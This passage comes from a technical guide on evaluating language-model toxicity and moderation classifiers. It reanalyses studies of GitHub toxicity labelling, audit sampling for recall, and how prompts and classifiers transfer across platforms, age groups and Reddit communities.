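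The direction depends on how researchers chose the negatives. In an invented example from the same article, a test for bacterial infection correctly classifies 97% of infected hospital patients and 97% of controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, where many uninfected people have sore throats, the figures are 72% and 92%. If one person in ten has an infection, 50% of positive results are correct, not the 78% implied by the hospital and clinic figures.

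False alarms can be very rare in ordinary traffic. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran ToxiCR, a detector built for code reviews, on 101.5 million GitHub comments on proposed code changes, and it flagged 0.74% of them. Two raters read 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 (89%) to be toxic, close to the 91% in ToxiCR's earlier tests. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. That rate does not carry over to a prompt that forecasts the course of a thread, because ToxiCR judges single comments. The raters also read only flagged comments, so their check does not measure how many toxic comments ToxiCR missed.

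### A small model, a validator and two reviewers

Rahman and colleagues wanted reliable labels for a collection of conversations too large to read. They had Ministral 3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, read each conversation once, judge whether it was toxic, and score it from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including hostility towards a person, hostility towards code, escalation, subtle criticism and signs of a friendly resolution.

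The eight scores go to a second model, the validator, which estimates whether Ministral's label is wrong. Rahman and colleagues trained the validator on the 898 labelled threads as a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its estimates depend mostly on escalation and subtle criticism, and little on open insults, presumably because Ministral seldom gets those wrong. People then review only the conversations the validator flags.

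In cross-validation on the 898 threads, the validator caught 69% of Ministral's errors, and 67.5% of the threads it flagged were misclassified. These figures imply that Ministral made 78 errors, of which 54 were among the 80 flagged threads. Flagging the threads that a second language model classified differently caught only about 4 of the 78.

The same reconstruction raises doubt about the choice of prompt. An alternative prompt, which asked for a confidence score and an explanation, seems to have produced only 42 errors. A random forest using its output flagged 101 threads, including 24 of the 42 errors. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, 18 errors would remain with the alternative and 24 with the chosen pipeline, but the alternative would require reviewers to read 21 more threads. Rahman and colleagues compared the validators by macro F1, which measures how well each validator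 finds errors but not how many errors each prompt produced.

On Raman and colleagues' 314 threads, Ministral made 17 errors, and the validator flagged 10 of them. The other seven were three toxic threads that Ministral missed and four false alarms, so its false-positive rate on these threads was at least 1.6%.

The main collection contains every English conversation that began in the 340 selected repositories between January 2024 and January 2025 and has at least two comments. Ministral labeled 805 of these 124,757 conversations toxic. Even if all 805 labels were wrong, its false-positive rate would be only 0.65%. With the same prompt, the model therefore had a far lower false-positive rate on ordinary conversations than on the older, partly heated ones, which is direct evidence that the 8% projection is pessimistic.

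The validator flagged 1,874 conversations, or 1.5%, and two reviewers changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic. This brought the number of toxic conversations to 946. The review took about 16 person-hours, or roughly half a minute per conversation. The reviewers saw Ministral's label and explanation. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, such suggestions swayed people's labels and made them more confident, so the reviewers may have left some errors in place.

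Rarity also lowered the validator's precision, because the validator is a classifier that detects Ministral's errors. Those errors made up 8.7% of the development threads but only about 0.24% of the large collection, according to the audit below. If the validator's error rates had stayed the same, 5% of its flags would have been correct. The actual figure was 9%, because its false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 1.4%. The projection was too low by a factor of nearly two, but it was much closer to the actual figure than the 67.5% precision from the development data.

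### Reworking the audit of 5,000 conversations

To find out what the validator had missed, Rahman and colleagues sampled 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations it had not flagged. The sample included 4,800 conversations that Ministral had labeled harmless and 200 that it had labeled toxic. They do not report how many of the 122,883 had each label, but only one split gives their estimate of 129 errors among all unflagged conversations.

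| Ministral's label | Unflagged conversations | Read | Wrong | Estimated errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | about 122,105 | 4,800 | 4 | 102 (28 to 260) |
| Toxic | about 778 | 200 | 7 | 27 (11 to 55) |

The paper reports 99.90% accuracy for the final labels, which have 129 errors in 124,757 conversations. That accuracy is nearly meaningless when toxicity is this rare, because labeling every conversation harmless would be about 99.2% accurate.

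Recall is more informative. Of the 946 conversations finally labelled toxic, about 27 are false alarms, so the pipeline correctly identified 919. Adding an estimated 102 that it missed gives 1,021 toxic conversations, of which the pipeline found 90%. If it missed as few as 28, recall is 97%, and if it missed as many as 260, recall is 78%. Precision is about 97%. These estimates assume that the reviewers were right about the flagged conversations.

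The published F1 of 0.972 for the toxic class describes Ministral's labels on the 5,000 sampled conversations and needs correcting for the full collection. In the sample, Ministral correctly labelled 193 conversations toxic, wrongly labelled 7 toxic and missed 4 toxic ones. Rahman and colleagues read about one in four of the unflagged conversations that Ministral had called toxic, but only one in 25 of those it had called harmless, so each miss in the sample represents about 25 in the collection. Weighting the sample to match the collection gives 751 correct toxic labels, 27 false alarms and 102 misses, for an F1 of 0.92. The interval for the number of misses alone gives an F1 between 0.84 and 0.96.

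Even the 0.92 covers only the conversations that the validator considered safe. If the flagged conversations are included with their original labels, Ministral found 764 of the 1,021 toxic conversations, for a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.84. Human review of 1.5% of the collection therefore raised recall by about 15 points, a good result for 16 hours of work.

The audit has the same weakness as the review, because readers had to decide whether Ministral's label was correct. If they overlooked as many toxic conversations as they found, the sample would contain eight instead of four, and recall would be 82%.

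Missed cases can also distort research findings. Before the review, toxic conversations seemed barely longer than harmless ones, with a Cliff's delta of 0.08 (0 means no difference). Afterwards it was 0.20, because Ministral had mostly missed toxicity in long discussions. If the 102 toxic conversations still missed are also long, the true effect is even larger. The share of toxic conversations is probably closer to 0.82% than to the published 0.76%.

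### The comparison with ToxiShield

Rahman and colleagues also used the 5,000 audited conversations to compare Ministral with ToxiShield, a browser extension by Anindya and colleagues. ToxiShield's toxicity filter is based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which Anindya and colleagues trained on code-review comments. Of their 38,761 comments, 10,120 were toxic. The filter's F1 on their test comments was 0.97. Rahman and colleagues retrained the filter with the published code and data. On the audited conversations, its F1 was 0.148, compared with 0.972 for Ministral.

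They attribute the low score to ToxiShield flagging too much, but it also seems to have missed many toxic conversations. The published scores imply that it found about 68 of the 197 toxic conversations and wrongly flagged about 656 of the 4,803 harmless ones. (One published score, a weighted F1 of 0.803, does not fit these counts, which give 0.88.) The false-positive rate of nearly 14% is about 20 times the rate implied by ToxiShield's own test, so ordinary traffic is not always easier for a classifier.

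The change from comments to conversations may explain much of this. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of comments will raise a false alarm in 14% of three-comment conversations if one flagged comment is enough to flag the whole conversation. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens, and Rahman and colleagues do not explain how they handled longer conversations. The threshold may also be wrong, because about 26% of the training comments were toxic. If a text scoring 0.5 had an even chance of being toxic in that mix, a text with the same score would have about a 2% chance where 0.76% of texts are toxic.

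The sample also favours Ministral. The validator had already removed the conversations on which Ministral was most likely to be wrong, but nobody removed those that were hardest for ToxiShield. Ministral's labels were wrong for 9% of the removed conversations and about 0.1% of the rest. Ministral had also found 193 of the 197 toxic conversations in the sample, because Rahman and colleagues drew 200 conversations from those it had labelled toxic. A detector would therefore get almost no credit for finding toxic conversations that Ministral missed.

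Ministral would very likely still outperform ToxiShield in a fair comparison on whole conversations. Reweighting the sample to match the unflagged collection lowers ToxiShield's F1 to about 0.03, because its false alarms then come from about 122,000 harmless conversations. Ministral's F1 on the whole collection is 0.84. The comparison does not show that ToxiShield performs poorly on single code-review comments, the task it was built for.

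For comparing several classifiers on one collection, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) recommends sampling separately from the texts that all of them flagged, that only some flagged and that none flagged. For Ministral and ToxiShield, this means dividing all 124,757 conversations, including those the validator flagged, into four groups to sample from: those flagged by both, by only Ministral, by only ToxiShield and by neither.

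### How to audit a classifier on ordinary text

1. Fix the classifier and run it on a collection of ordinary text. Keep its original labels even if people later correct them, so that the audit can measure the model alone as well as the model with review.
2. Draw random samples from the flagged and the unflagged texts separately. Webber found that spending about 20% of the labels on flagged texts and 80% on unflagged ones gives nearly the narrowest interval for recall in many situations, at the cost of a less certain precision.
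3. Divide the unflagged texts further by the classifier's score, and read more of the suspicious ones.
4. Shuffle the samples together and have people label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
5. Multiply the number of toxic texts found in each group by the group's size and divide by the number read. Recall is the estimate for the flagged groups divided by the estimate for all groups.
6. Calculate an interval for recall. Webber's method repeatedly draws plausible numbers of toxic texts for each group, given what the sample contained, and computes recall each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Rahman and colleagues' audit, this gives about 79% to 96%.

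The third step can save a lot of reading. Suppose 12,000 of the 122,105 conversations that Ministral classified as harmless have suspicious scores, and these contain 90 of the 102 misses. Reading 4,800 conversations at random would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 51. Reading 2,400 with suspicious scores and 2,400 of the rest would reduce the standard error to about 32. Random sampling would need 12,500 readings to be as precise. In a simulation by the Reserve Bank of Australia, sampling equally from ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014 (*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, 2025).

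Dobi and colleagues give each item its own chance of selection, based on its views and risk score, instead of sampling from groups. A small constant keeps that chance above zero for items with low scores. In their simulation, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Favouring high scores much more strongly made the interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrower one, because a few items then carried very large weights. Marchant (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, also updates the selection chances as labels come in.

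### How many texts to read

An audit that finds no missed cases can easily be falsely reassuring. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) discusses a cervical-cancer screening study that reported a recall of 100% because none of the women who tested negative and had a follow-up examination turned out to be ill. If one of them had been ill, the estimate would have fallen to 70%. Webber points out that developers who check their own classifiers have a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss.

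The remedy is to decide in advance how many misses are tolerable. If a classifier has found *G* toxic texts and its recall is to be at least *t*, the number of misses can be at most

***A* = *G* × (1 − *t*) / *t***

*SemReuse* (2026), a paper on reusing stored answers to database queries, uses this limit to calculate sample sizes. If *A* of *M* unflagged texts are toxic, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is at most (1 − *A*/*M*)ⁿ. For this to be below 5%, *n* has to be about 3*M*/*A*. If the sample contains one toxic text, *n* has to be about 4.7*M*/*A*, and if it contains four, about 9.2*M*/*A*.

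The next table applies this to the 122,105 conversations that Ministral classified as harmless and the validator did not flag, with *G* set to 919. A strict guarantee would require using a lower limit for *G*. The larger sample sizes are somewhat too high because the formula does not account for the collection being finite.

| Recall to guarantee | Misses allowed | Texts to read if none is a miss | If one is | If four are |
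|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 102 | 3,600 | 5,700 | 10,900 |
| 95% | 48 | 7,600 | 12,000 | 23,100 |

Rahman and colleagues' audit found four misses in 4,800 readings, which supports a guarantee of about 80%, although the best estimate is 90%. To guarantee 90%, they would have needed about 10,900 readings with no more than four misses, less than half the miss rate they found. At the rate they found, even a much larger sample would probably not have been enough, because the estimated 102 misses are already the most that a 90% guarantee allows.

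The column for samples without a miss gives the minimum sample size, which is usually too small to plan around. Even if the true recall were 97%, a sample of 3,600 would more likely than not contain at least one miss, and the 90% guarantee would then fail. A researcher can choose a larger sample at the start, or set a rule in advance for extending it that accounts for checking the results more than once. Reading more texts until the estimate reaches the target would bring back the selection effects that a sealed test set is meant to prevent.

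## Testing on other platforms and communities

A gaming forum moderator who uses the same prompt as a GitHub classifier cannot rely on error rates from an audit of GitHub traffic, because players write, joke and insult each other differently from GitHub users. Cross-domain transfer is how well a classifier developed in one domain, such as a platform or community, performs in another. Performance can change even between message types on the same site, as ToxiShield's low score on whole GitHub conversations suggested.

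When testers move a prompt to a new platform, they keep its definitions, worked examples and decision threshold, and the language model stays the same. This makes transfer easier to study than with a trained classifier, whose source data have changed many weights that nobody can read. Everything the prompt brings from its old platform fits on a page or two, so a tester can replace one part at a time and rerun the classifier on the same labelled comments.

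The definition, examples and threshold can each fail separately on a new platform. A definition written for GitHub may exempt blunt criticism of code but have no rule for players who jokingly threaten to "kill" each other in the next match. Examples about lazy bug reports may make the model focus on insults to someone's competence. The threshold may be wrong even if the wording suits the new platform, as Llama's was on the older GitHub threads.

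### A table of sources and targets

A source-by-target table has one row for each platform where a prompt was tuned and one column for each platform where it is tested. Suppose a team has 200 toxic and 800 harmless held-out comments from each of GitHub, Reddit and an online game's chat, all labelled using the same definition. The team tunes one prompt per platform on separate development comments. Before looking at any data, it also writes a plain prompt with a two-sentence definition, no examples and a threshold of 50.

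The scores below are invented. They are balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of harmful comments that the prompt flags) and the share of harmless comments that it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.50 no matter how common harmful comments are.

| Prompt | GitHub | Reddit | Game chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, untuned | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Tuned on GitHub | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
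| Tuned on Reddit | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Tuned on game chat | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The GitHub prompt scores 0.88 on GitHub text and 0.61 on game chat. Game chat appears to be harder to classify, since even the prompt tuned on it scores only 0.70, so the GitHub prompt is probably less overfitted than the drop alone suggests.

Two controls make it possible to split the fall. Call the GitHub prompt's score on GitHub *home* and its score on the new platform *moved*. On the new platform, *local* is the score of the prompt tuned there and *plain* is the score of the untuned prompt. Then

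**home − moved = (home − local) + (local − plain) + (plain − moved)**

| GitHub prompt moved to | Total fall | Harder target | No local tuning | Harm from GitHub tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Game chat | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Two thirds of the drop on game chat would have occurred even with a prompt written for game chat. The comments may be short and full of slang, or the annotators may have had access to voice chat that the model did not. Only the last column shows the loss caused by the GitHub rules and threshold. There is no such loss on Reddit, but tuning on GitHub improved on the plain prompt by only 0.01 there, compared with 0.08 on GitHub. Because the gain did not carry over, this is also prompt overfitting, though it did no harm.

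The team can easily check the threshold separately by keeping the GitHub wording and choosing a new threshold on game-chat development comments. If the score rises from 0.61 to 0.65, the old threshold caused most of the drop. Removing the GitHub examples or the narrowest rules might recover the rest. TextReg, which discourages long prompts full of narrow rules, is meant to reduce the loss from those rules.

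The split is reliable only if the comparison is well controlled. If the team spends a week on the GitHub prompt and an afternoon on the game-chat one, the local score will be too low and the target will look harder than it is. With test sets of this size, a single score has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the −0.01 for Reddit cannot be distinguished from zero. Labels made under different definitions would also contribute to the fall, and only relabelling can isolate their effect.

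### Leaving one domain out

A moderator usually borrows a prompt that someone developed on several sources, and leave-one-domain-out testing imitates this. The team tunes a prompt on GitHub and Reddit together, tests it on game chat, and repeats the process until each platform has been left out once. The three scores suggest only roughly how such a prompt might do on a fourth, unlabelled platform, because three platforms are a small sample no matter how many comments each one supplies. The plain and local prompts serve as controls here too.

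Researchers often hold out one dataset while keeping several others from the same platform, which tests the classifier on new annotators and a new search method more than on a new domain.

Someone who has written rules for game chat cannot forget them when writing a prompt that is meant to be developed without game chat data. Training a fresh model or running an automatic prompt optimiser from the same plain prompt each time avoids this problem. If people do the tuning, a different person should write each of the three prompts, without access to data from the platform on which that prompt will be tested.

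### What happened to trained classifiers

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from classifiers with trained weights. In 2019, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck trained and tested classifiers on four English datasets of abusive language, and macro F1 dropped by 2 to 30 percentage points between datasets, according to Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*.

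Later work found several reasons why classifiers trained on one dataset do worse on others. Datasets gathered around one topic taught classifiers the topic's words. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that classifiers also relied on particular slurs or names of minorities and missed hate phrased in other ways. When a few accounts had written much of a dataset's abuse and their posts appeared in both the training and test sets, a classifier could do well by learning their style. Datasets also defined their labels differently. A prompt has no trained weights to store such shortcuts, but its author can produce the same effect by including a slur list or a topical exception.

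#### From OLID to MLMA

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause lowers performance. They trained mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on OLID, a dataset of English tweets labelled as offensive or not. The model's macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in three languages. Flagging every English text in MLMA would have scored 0.47.

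Because the language had not changed, Ren and colleagues attribute the whole loss of 0.364 to the datasets, and mainly to what the annotators counted as offensive. The definitions do differ greatly. MLMA's creators searched for words that refer to identity groups, so the dataset contains much indirect prejudice without swearing, and Ren and colleagues counted every text as offensive unless its only label was "normal".

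But the share of offensive texts also differed: about 28% of OLID's test tweets are offensive, compared with 88% of the English MLMA texts. The OLID scores imply a recall of 68% and a false-positive rate of about 10%. With the same error rates and MLMA's share of offensive texts, macro F1 would have been about 0.61. The difference in share can therefore explain around half of the loss, without any difference in definitions or vocabulary.

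The correction also changes their comparison between a new dataset and a new language. The classifier scored 0.366 on French and 0.254 on Arabic, and Ren and colleagues attributed additional drops of 0.065 and 0.177 to the new language, well below the drop they attributed to the new dataset. Those two test sets have more harmless texts than the English one, which should have made them easier on this measure. Adjusting for the mix of harmless and harmful texts reduces the dataset drop to about 0.18 and increases the language drops to about 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic, so the change of language seems to have lowered the Arabic score more than the change of dataset did.

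Training the classifier further on 500 English MLMA texts raised its score on that dataset to 0.510 but reduced its average on OLID from 0.795 to 0.435, with three runs ranging from 0.248 to 0.686. Prompts have an advantage here because a team can write a second prompt for a second platform and leave the first unchanged.

#### Implicit hate

Implicit hate expresses prejudice through hints, sarcasm or coded terms. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, tested how well classifiers trained on one collection of implicit hate work on others. The collections included IHC (tweets from US extremist groups) and SBIC (posts from Reddit and Twitter labelled for offensiveness and bias). In one experiment, they kept the language model NV-Embed fixed and trained only a small classifier on the numbers it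 uses to represent each text. They tabulate the macro F1 scores, out of 100, by training and test collection.

| Trained on | Tested on IHC | Tested on SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| IHC | 79.8 | 72.7 |
| SBIC | 63.6 | 85.6 |

When tested on the same dataset, the classifier trained on the other dataset scores lower than the one trained on that dataset, by 13 points on SBIC and 16 on IHC. Comparing each classifier's scores across the two datasets makes SBIC look like a much worse training source, because the classifier trained on SBIC drops 22 points on IHC, while the one trained on IHC drops only 7 on SBIC. Most of that difference arises because IHC is the harder dataset. Even the classifier trained on IHC scores only 79.8 on it, while the one trained on SBIC scores 85.6 on SBIC.

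A method's score on test data from its training dataset was a poor guide to how well it would do on other datasets. LAHN, an earlier method built on a variant of BERT, scored 80.6 on IHC, and a fully retrained NV-Embed scored 81.2. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, LAHN scored 64.5 and NV-Embed scored 84.8. The small gap on IHC gave almost no indication of the 20-point gap on ToxiGen. Retrained chat models did not have NV-Embed's advantage. Llama 3 8B scored 78.4 on IHC and 63.4 on ToxiGen.

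Gains from training tend to be smaller on data from new sources, as the gain from prompt tuning was in the invented table. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained a small Llama model on seven datasets. Its F1 rose by 10.0 points on those datasets' test sets and by 5.2 on nine other datasets. The difference cannot be attributed to platforms alone, because some of the nine are in Spanish, which the training data lacked, and the researchers merged hate, abuse and offensiveness into one label.

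### A plain prompt against training on other datasets

*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) is a larger study that compares prompting with training. The researchers trained HIPPO, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3, on 36 combined English datasets of hateful and offensive text, with about 650,000 training examples. They tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets.

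The researchers compared three conditions. In zero-shot prompting, Qwen3 received no additional training, only a short instruction without examples. In leave-one-dataset-out training, they trained a separate model for each of the nine datasets, using only the other eight. In full training, the training data also included the target dataset's own training examples. They ran the same zero-shot prompts on GPT5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

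The averages over all 17 tasks combine very different kinds of work, including rewriting toxic sentences, so the table also averages the published scores over the 15 classification tasks and over the five that require only deciding whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynistic. Most scores are F1, out of 100.

| Tasks | Prompt only, Qwen3 | Prompt only, GPT5-mini | Trained without the target | Trained with the target |
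|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no questions | 67.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| All 15 classification tasks | 52.4 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Training on other people's datasets raised Qwen3's scores by about 6 points in each row. GPT5-mini matched or slightly beat the result on classification without that training. A moderator with no labelled data from the new site could therefore do about as well by choosing a stronger general model as by training a small one on hundreds of thousands of examples from elsewhere.

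Training on data from the target dataset added another 5 points on the yes-or-no questions and 13 on classification as a whole. The extra gain comes largely from finer questions, such as which kind of sexism a post expresses, because each dataset has its own categories for these. The dataset HatEval, for example, has two follow-up questions about hateful tweets, whether they target an individual and whether they are aggressive. The average score on these two questions was 33.3 with a prompt, 29.3 after training on the other datasets, and 80.0 once training included HatEval's own examples.

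Six of the 17 scores fell below the zero-shot result when the target dataset was left out of training. Three of the six are for deciding whether an insult is aimed at anyone in particular. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ in their guidelines or collection methods, and note that 51% of the relevant training texts in HatEval are targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. On three tasks, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than even full training.

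The zero-shot scores probably understate how well prompting can work. Edman and colleagues did not optimise the prompts or include the datasets' definitions, which many of the datasets lacked. They tried adding examples, but every version with examples scored lower than the prompt without them. The study also held out datasets rather than whole platforms. When OffensEval, a collection of tweets, was held out, the model still trained on many other Twitter datasets, so its score of 73.2 is weak evidence of how well it would work on a platform absent from training.

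### Text that only young people find toxic

Sometimes the new domain is a group of readers. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 66 young people in China, aged 13 to 21, for messages that they found toxic but adults did not. The participants submitted messages they had received, and three adult researchers kept the ones they considered harmless. The participants also marked texts from public datasets that adult annotators had labelled harmless. This gave 5,092 utterances. GPT-4o missed one that translates as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not".

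The researchers tried three prompts on five language models. The direct prompt described the task, the target-based prompt added that the readers were young, and the meta-based prompt supplied details such as the reader's age, the reader's gender and features of the text. The last column shows results with retraining added, which changes the models' weights.

| Model | Direct prompt | Meta-based prompt | Meta-based prompt, retrained model |
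|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.677 | – |
| GLM-4 | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.540 | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.495 | 0.572 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.566 | 0.599 | 0.563 |

Judging by the published scores of the study's trained classifiers, about 57% of the test texts were toxic to young readers, so flagging every text would give a baseline accuracy of about 57%. With the direct prompt, only GPT-4o and GLM-4 beat that baseline. Adding details about the reader and the text to the prompt raised every model's accuracy, by 1 to 12 points. For most models, naming only the audience helped less.

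Perspective API, the comment-scoring service, classified only 44% of the Chinese teenagers' messages correctly. Adults had judged every message in the collection harmless, so a classifier that agreed with them perfectly would flag nothing and be right about 43% of the time. Perspective's low accuracy could therefore come from applying adult standards or from handling Chinese slang poorly, and this test cannot show which. Adding texts that both adults and young people find toxic would help, because a classifier with adult standards should flag those.

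### Communities with their own rules

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's thousands of communities, called subreddits. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) counts 67,545 different rules in 5,225 of them. Some norms hold across the whole site, others are common to a group of subreddits, and others belong to only one, according to research summarised in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). Moving a prompt from one subreddit to another can therefore change the correct answer, even though the platform, language and comment length stay the same.

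#### GPT-3.5 with the rules of 95 subreddits

In an early test, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (*Watch Your Language*, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's decisions with those of moderators on 95 subreddits. They put each subreddit's description and rules in the prompt and asked whether the model would remove a comment. For each subreddit, they aimed for 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that moderators had left up.

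In the median subreddit, accuracy was 63.7%, precision 83% and recall 39.8%. The model was usually right when it flagged something for removal, but it missed most of what moderators had removed. Accuracy ranged from 81.5% in r/movies to 38.5% in r/askscience, where experts answer science questions.

The lowest accuracy, for r/askscience, is partly an artefact of the mix of test comments. Kumar and colleagues call it worse than a coin toss, but their published precision (0.87) and recall (0.11) fit that accuracy only if about two thirds of the test comments were removed comments, instead of half. On an even split, accuracy would be about 55%. The model scored poorly because it flagged very few comments, not because it got the subreddit's norms backwards.

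The comparison also matches moderators' decisions from 2016 and 2017 with rules that the researchers downloaded years later. Some removals may have followed rules that had since changed, and the model could not have inferred the earlier rules from the text it was given, whatever the prompt.

#### A different rule or a worse classifier

Moderators' decisions can be a misleading test of a classifier, because the classifier may correctly apply a rule that the moderators do not use. For example, a science forum's moderators might remove 100 comments, 30 for insults and 70 for speculation. If a toxicity prompt from another forum flags 24 of the insults and none of the speculation, its recall is 24% against all the removals but 80% against the insults, the only removed comments that fit its definition. The moderators need a separate prompt for speculation, because expanding the toxicity prompt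 to cover it would make that prompt worse at identifying toxicity.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) extracts the words and phrases associated with removals in different communities and finds that the communities enforce seemingly shared norms very differently, including how much rough language they tolerate. If two subreddits both have a rule that reads "be civil" but enforce it differently, a classifier whose prompt quotes the rule will label the same comment the same way for both, and one group of moderators will appear to disagree with it.

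A tester can check for this by grouping the errors by the moderators' recorded reasons for removal, if any, and by asking moderators to relabel a sample under the prompt's definition. Comments that stayed up are weaker evidence than removals because moderators may not have seen them.

#### Newer tests of the same idea

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, *PluRule*, with 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities, covering 2,885 rules in nine languages. They report that even GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, performed only slightly better than a trivial baseline. They also found that violations of rules that nearly all communities share, such as those on civility and self-promotion, were easier to detect than violations of other rules.

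The test pairs each violation with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, and a correct answer for the violation has to name the rule it breaks. A program that always answers "no rule broken" therefore scores 50% without catching any violations. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's figures for GPT-5.2, which scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment. It identified the exact rule in 41% of the violations and wrongly objected to 31% of the acceptable comments. Its best score with surrounding context was 57.7%. That is poor for automatic removal, but the model is more useful for flagging comments for a human moderator than its small lead over the 50% baseline might suggest.

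Mazzoni and Failla used PluRule to test whether written rules are enough. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions as a language model does but return a choice with a probability instead of generated text. Each model received the community's rules, first alone and then with precedents, which were the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decisions on them. The possible answers were the same in both conditions. They repeated the comparison with Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the dataset HateModerate divides into 41 categories.

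| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Full PluRule test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev a great deal. In the six large subreddits, they raised the share of violations for which it identified the right rule from 37% to 62%, and it flagged acceptable comments only very slightly more often. The gain on the full test set was smaller, possibly because good precedents were scarce: the researchers drew them only from the training data, and most communities in that set are much smaller. Precedents hardly helped Laya on Reddit. They more than doubled its score on Facebook's policy, but from a very low start.

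In such tests, a classifier can score higher by flagging fewer comments, without judging them any better. When Mazzoni and Failla let Jev choose only among the rules that appeared in its precedents, without the rule texts, its score on the full test set rose to 58.3%, above GPT-5.2's best, because it left more comments alone. It identified only 26.5% of the violations in this setup.

Training models to read rules may be another way to make classifiers work in new communities. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) used data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network, to train small models to read a community's full set of rules and choose the one a comment breaks. The models worked well for communities and rules that were not in their training data. Unlike Jev's result, this one depends on trained weights, so it does not show that a prompt alone would do as well.

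### Is local tuning still needed?

Some people expect general models to make domain tuning unnecessary. They argue that a model trained on most of the public internet has already learned how gamers and programmers talk, so a short definition is enough and tuning mostly adds rules that fail elsewhere. The HIPPO experiments fit this view for broad questions, since GPT5-mini with an unoptimised prompt did as well as a small model trained on other datasets. Stronger models also seem to depend less on the prompt's wording. In *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, the standard deviation of macro F1 across prompt variants fell from about 0.073 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.032 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues found that adding site-wide etiquette or a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt changed F1 by at most 0.02 in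 the three subreddits where they tried this.

Stable answers can still be wrong for a community, and a model cannot infer from general knowledge what a particular group of moderators considers acceptable. This is a reason to give the model local definitions and examples. *Decoding the Rule Book* reports that language models given instructions reach only moderate accuracy and struggle with community-specific rules beyond incivility and hate speech. Jev's gains from precedents also support providing local context, as do the improvements when models received details about young readers.

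The evidence for examples is more mixed than the evidence for local standards. On OLID's tweets, adding similar labelled examples raised Jev's chance of ranking a random offensive tweet above a random inoffensive one from 0.789 to 0.816, but lowered Laya's from 0.800 to 0.702. In the study of young readers, adding examples to the meta-based prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.677 to 0.700 and lowered Llama's from 0.572 to 0.482. Earlier experiments found similarly mixed results for definitions, with a dataset's own definition helping about as often as it hurt.

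A plain prompt on a strong model is a sensible default for a broad question, such as whether a comment insults someone, and a prompt tuned on another platform should replace it only if it performs better. For a rule specific to one community, prompts with only the written rule have done poorly, so adding past moderation decisions is worth trying. These studies provide much less evidence about how hand-tuned prompts perform in new domains. They either trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, or compared different prompts on one target. None of them tested tuned prompts from each source on each target with both controls.

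A moderator can test the classifier on a new community with a few hundred labelled comments from it and four versions of the classifier: the plain prompt, the borrowed prompt, the plain prompt with local rules, and the same with local examples taken from comments outside the test set. If two versions give different answers on 15% of 400 comments, one must be right on about 15 more comments than the other, or 4 percentage points, before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Comparing four versions requires a somewhat larger difference, and the best version's final score should come from a fresh set of comments.

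## Checking whether errors fall unequally on groups of people

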